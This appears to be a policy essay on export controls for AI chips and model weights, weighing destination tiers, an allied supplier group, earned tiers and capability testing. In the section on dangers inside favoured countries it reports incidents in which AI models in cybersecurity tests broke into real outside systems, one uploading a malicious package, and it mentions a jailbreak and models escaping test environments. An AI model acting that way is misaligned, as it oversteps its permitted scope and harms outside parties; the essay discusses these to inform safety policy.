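In theory, the supply of AI chips is easier to control than the supply of missiles ever was. About a dozen countries already had Scud missiles when the missile regime began, whereas nearly all of the best AI chips depend on companies in the United States and a few friendly places.

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much slower, so its output would be about 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated 4 percent under what it considered very aggressive assumptions about Huawei's production. The Hudson Institute cites Institute for Progress figures that put Huawei at 1 to 2 percent of American output.

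Even this output relies on foreign parts. By Epoch's estimate, about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use high-bandwidth memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and half make do with a slower kind. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The main allied suppliers are these:

| Place | What its companies provide |
|---|---|
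| Taiwan | TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, with about twice as many transistors per square millimetre as China's best factory can manage |
| South Korea | Samsung and SK Hynix make high-bandwidth memory |
| Netherlands | ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron and others make further chipmaking equipment |

These governments have cooperated only partly. After October 2022, American toolmakers had to withdraw their engineers from China's advanced chip lines. According to Rhodium, their foreign competitors had to withdraw only engineers with American passports. By early 2025 Japan and the Netherlands had restricted spare parts and upgrades, but they still let their companies service machines already in Chinese factories. The companies had service contracts to protect, but they also made the reasonable argument that Chinese engineers would quickly take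 over the work and that foreign suppliers would no longer be able to see what the factories were doing.

Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. This gives chip controls several years to work, provided the allies don't loosen their own. American sellers may still face competition in some foreign markets. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. If Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output, that would be 88,000 H100 equivalents, less than two countries' allocations under the AI Diffusion Rule. That could be enough to win over one or two governments that Washington had annoyed, though not to supply the world.

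Item tiers are also easier for allies to share than destination tiers. The Dutch government can agree with Washington on which machines are sensitive, but it could hardly adopt a list that ranks Poland below Germany, because the Netherlands belongs to the EU single market with both.

The suppliers of model weights don't act together at all. Chinese developers publish strong models, and no group of governments without China can stop them.

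### What a refusal would cost

Few civilian buyers need a rocket that can carry half a tonne for 300 kilometres, so refusing nearly all of them was tolerable. AI chips have wider civilian uses, and BIS itself expected advanced models to help with drug development, climate modelling and teaching. It also thought foreign companies might find useful applications that American ones would not, and that the world would miss some of the benefits unless vetted foreign buyers could get either large quantities of chips or the models.

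A presumption of denial for chips is therefore sustainable only against a few destinations. If it applied to everyone, it would block far more hospitals and universities than weapons programmes. The AI Diffusion Rule avoided blocking hospitals by allowing small orders, but companies with plans as large as Reliance's still depended on how the US government viewed their own governments.

Export rules can be stricter for model weights because a customer can use a model without holding its weights. Similarly, a country that can't buy a space launcher can still pay someone else to launch its satellite.

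The drawback is that customers depend on continued access, as foreign users of Fable 5 found in June 2026. A customer with its own copy of the weights could have kept working, so a bank or ministry has good reason to want one. If it can't get the weights of an American model, it may settle for a published Chinese model. The presumption of denial on large drones gave way once other countries were selling them, and a presumption of denial on weights would come under similar pressure whenever a published model was nearly as good.

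### Dangers inside the favoured countries

Some of the dangers of frontier AI cross borders. A spy can steal model weights in California and send them abroad, or a company can sell chips that end up with a foreign army. Export controls can make both harder, though preventing theft is mainly the job of the developer's security staff.

A developer can also cause harm without exporting anything. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted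 evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

All three companies are American, so the AI Diffusion Rule would have put them in its most trusted tier. Refusing chips or weights to foreigners would not have prevented the incidents. The incidents are evidence that this kind of accident can happen, but they provide little evidence of how bad the next one will be.

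Destination tiers limit the number of places where such accidents can occur, but most of the computing power is already in the favoured countries. A government that wants to prevent accidents there needs domestic rules on testing, containment and security.

BIS came close to acknowledging this in the AI Diffusion Rule, which quoted a presidential memorandum warning that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked sufficient protections. Spreading AI in stages might have left time for safety work, but an export rule could not make an American developer use the time for that work if it was training a model at home for American customers.

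### The case for tiers

The strongest argument for tiers is that they gain time when a year or two could matter a great deal. The Institute for Progress estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power from chips made in 2026 as China would. Unrestricted sales of H200s could have cut that advantage to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. These figures depend on the institute's assumptions, including how far developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic, but even the 6.7 figure implies that the policy on one chip could change the balance a lot.

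Defenders can use the time to fix the software flaws that a new model finds before hostile governments have a model as good. Researchers can study each generation of models while only a few companies hold it. If the leading developers find that a model is too dangerous to continue with, they can slow down without a rival overtaking them within weeks.

Concentrating the largest clusters also makes them easier to guard. Intelligence services can help protect a small number of sites in countries whose police and courts they know, but not hundreds of sites wherever electricity is cheap. As long as buyers need American chips, the US government can ask for something in return. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that this leverage might erode as China learned to make advanced chips at scale. If Epoch's forecast is right, that won't happen this decade.

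So far US officials have mostly asked for secure data centres, protection against diversion to China and investment in the United States. A licence could also require the buyer to test its models for dangerous behaviour. Nothing about export licensing rules this out, but officials have had other priorities.

By Epoch's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A safety standard for these five companies would cover much more computing power than licences for every second-tier country, and the United States could impose the standard more directly, through domestic law.

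### The case against tiers

Critics can reply that tiers also give other countries a reason to leave the American system. CSIS thought second-tier countries would not simply choose between Washington and Beijing. Several might together build AI systems slightly behind the frontier, good enough for most purposes and free of American conditions. Chinese developers, who publish many of their models, would be natural partners. Washington would then lose influence gradually, with no open break to respond to.

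The AI Diffusion Rule would have strengthened this incentive to publish model weights, because a foreign company that had trained a very large model on American chips could have escaped the control on its weights by publishing them. Anyone worried about misuse would prefer that the weights stay unpublished.

Tiers may also make governments less careful at home. Officials who think frontier AI becomes dangerous when the wrong country gets it will probably spend their effort on customs and licences. The 2026 incidents suggest that at least some of that effort should address what companies do in their own test environments.

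The balance of these arguments depends largely on how long the advantage has to last. CSIS acknowledged that Washington might accept alienating the second tier if it thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, was two or three years away and its spread extremely dangerous. In that time, resentful countries can do little to build an alternative, and officials may need to revise a threshold only once or twice. Over ten years, the quotas fall out of step with the technology, resentment builds and Huawei's chips get better.

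The case for withholding advanced chips from China holds up against most of these objections, at least until 2030. The case for ranking friendly countries is much weaker, because ranking them does the most diplomatic damage and most of them were never going to build a frontier cluster.

### A supplier group for AI chips

Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, and the researcher Emily Weinstein argued in *COCOM's Daughter?* (2022) for a new export control regime among allied producer countries. COCOM was the committee through which Western governments coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc. Existing regimes deal mainly with weapons of mass destruction and conventional arms, which leaves out many of the reasons for controlling AI chips.

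A group for AI chips could be small, because the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would cover most of the supply. They could borrow the missile regime's shared list and its practice of not undercutting one another. Under that practice, if Washington refused to let an American company service a machine in a Chinese factory, Japanese officials would have to consult Washington before letting a Japanese company do the work.

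Such a group would do the most to make suppliers act together, and a new American president could not abolish it alone. It would do less to keep thresholds up to date. The missile regime's members talked for more than two years without agreeing on slow drones, and Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips roughly every year. The group would do better to agree on a formula, such as a fraction of the speed of the fastest chip on sale, and let engineers update the threshold. Taiwan's membership would be awkward because most governments don't recognise it as a state.

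Members would still have to decide how many chips a harmless buyer may have. The group would have no control over Chinese model weights or accidents in its own members' laboratories.

### Tiers that a buyer can earn

CSIS wanted second-tier countries to have a set procedure for moving up. A bolder proposal would ignore alliances for most of the world and grade each data centre by its security. A site in Warsaw that passed a security inspection would get the same chips as one in Frankfurt. The AI Diffusion Rule's validated status did this only partly, because a company's home country still determined how many chips it could have.

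Earned tiers are the best of these proposals for civilian users, because a refused buyer can find out what to fix and apply again. They would also remove most of the insult that Poland objected to. If American and German sites had to meet the same standard, earned tiers would reduce the risk of theft in the favoured countries, where the AI Diffusion Rule required little more than a certificate from chip buyers.

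Guards and inspections can't fully replace trust in a government, because a state can order even a well-guarded company to hand over its weights, so China and a few others would have to stay outside the scheme. Earned tiers also don't keep a quota from drifting or get the suppliers to cooperate. Nor does physical security make a model safe. Anthropic's tests went wrong because of a configuration mistake and the models' own behaviour, and physical security would have prevented neither.

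### Thresholds set by testing

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using training compute only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, including tests of its capabilities, and the results would help determine what precautions it needs. The paper was about AI regulation in general, but the idea carries over to exports. A developer would notify officials before a very large training run. If tests showed that the finished model was dangerous, its weights would go into Category I. Otherwise, the developer could export them with few restrictions.

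Testing capabilities directly is the best way to find the right item to control and keep the threshold meaningful. A test of whether a model can break into a well-defended network measures the same ability whatever chips or algorithms produced it. The filter for choosing which models to test would still drift, though, and a small specialised biology model could fall below it.

Tests of AI models are less dependable than measurements of a rocket. Government review before release did not prevent the jailbreak of Fable 5. Officials would have to retest models as people discovered new ways to use them. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so developers would have to guard its weights before they knew whether it was dangerous.

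Testing would not make Chinese developers cooperate. It could ease the conflict with civilian use by exempting models found to be harmless, but buyers would still lose access to some useful ones. It is also more directly relevant to accidents than the other two proposals. If testers found that a model tended to break out of its test environment, a government could require the developer to contain it at home as well as to get a licence before exporting it. The duty to contain it at home would probably matter more, and it would need a law other than an export rule.
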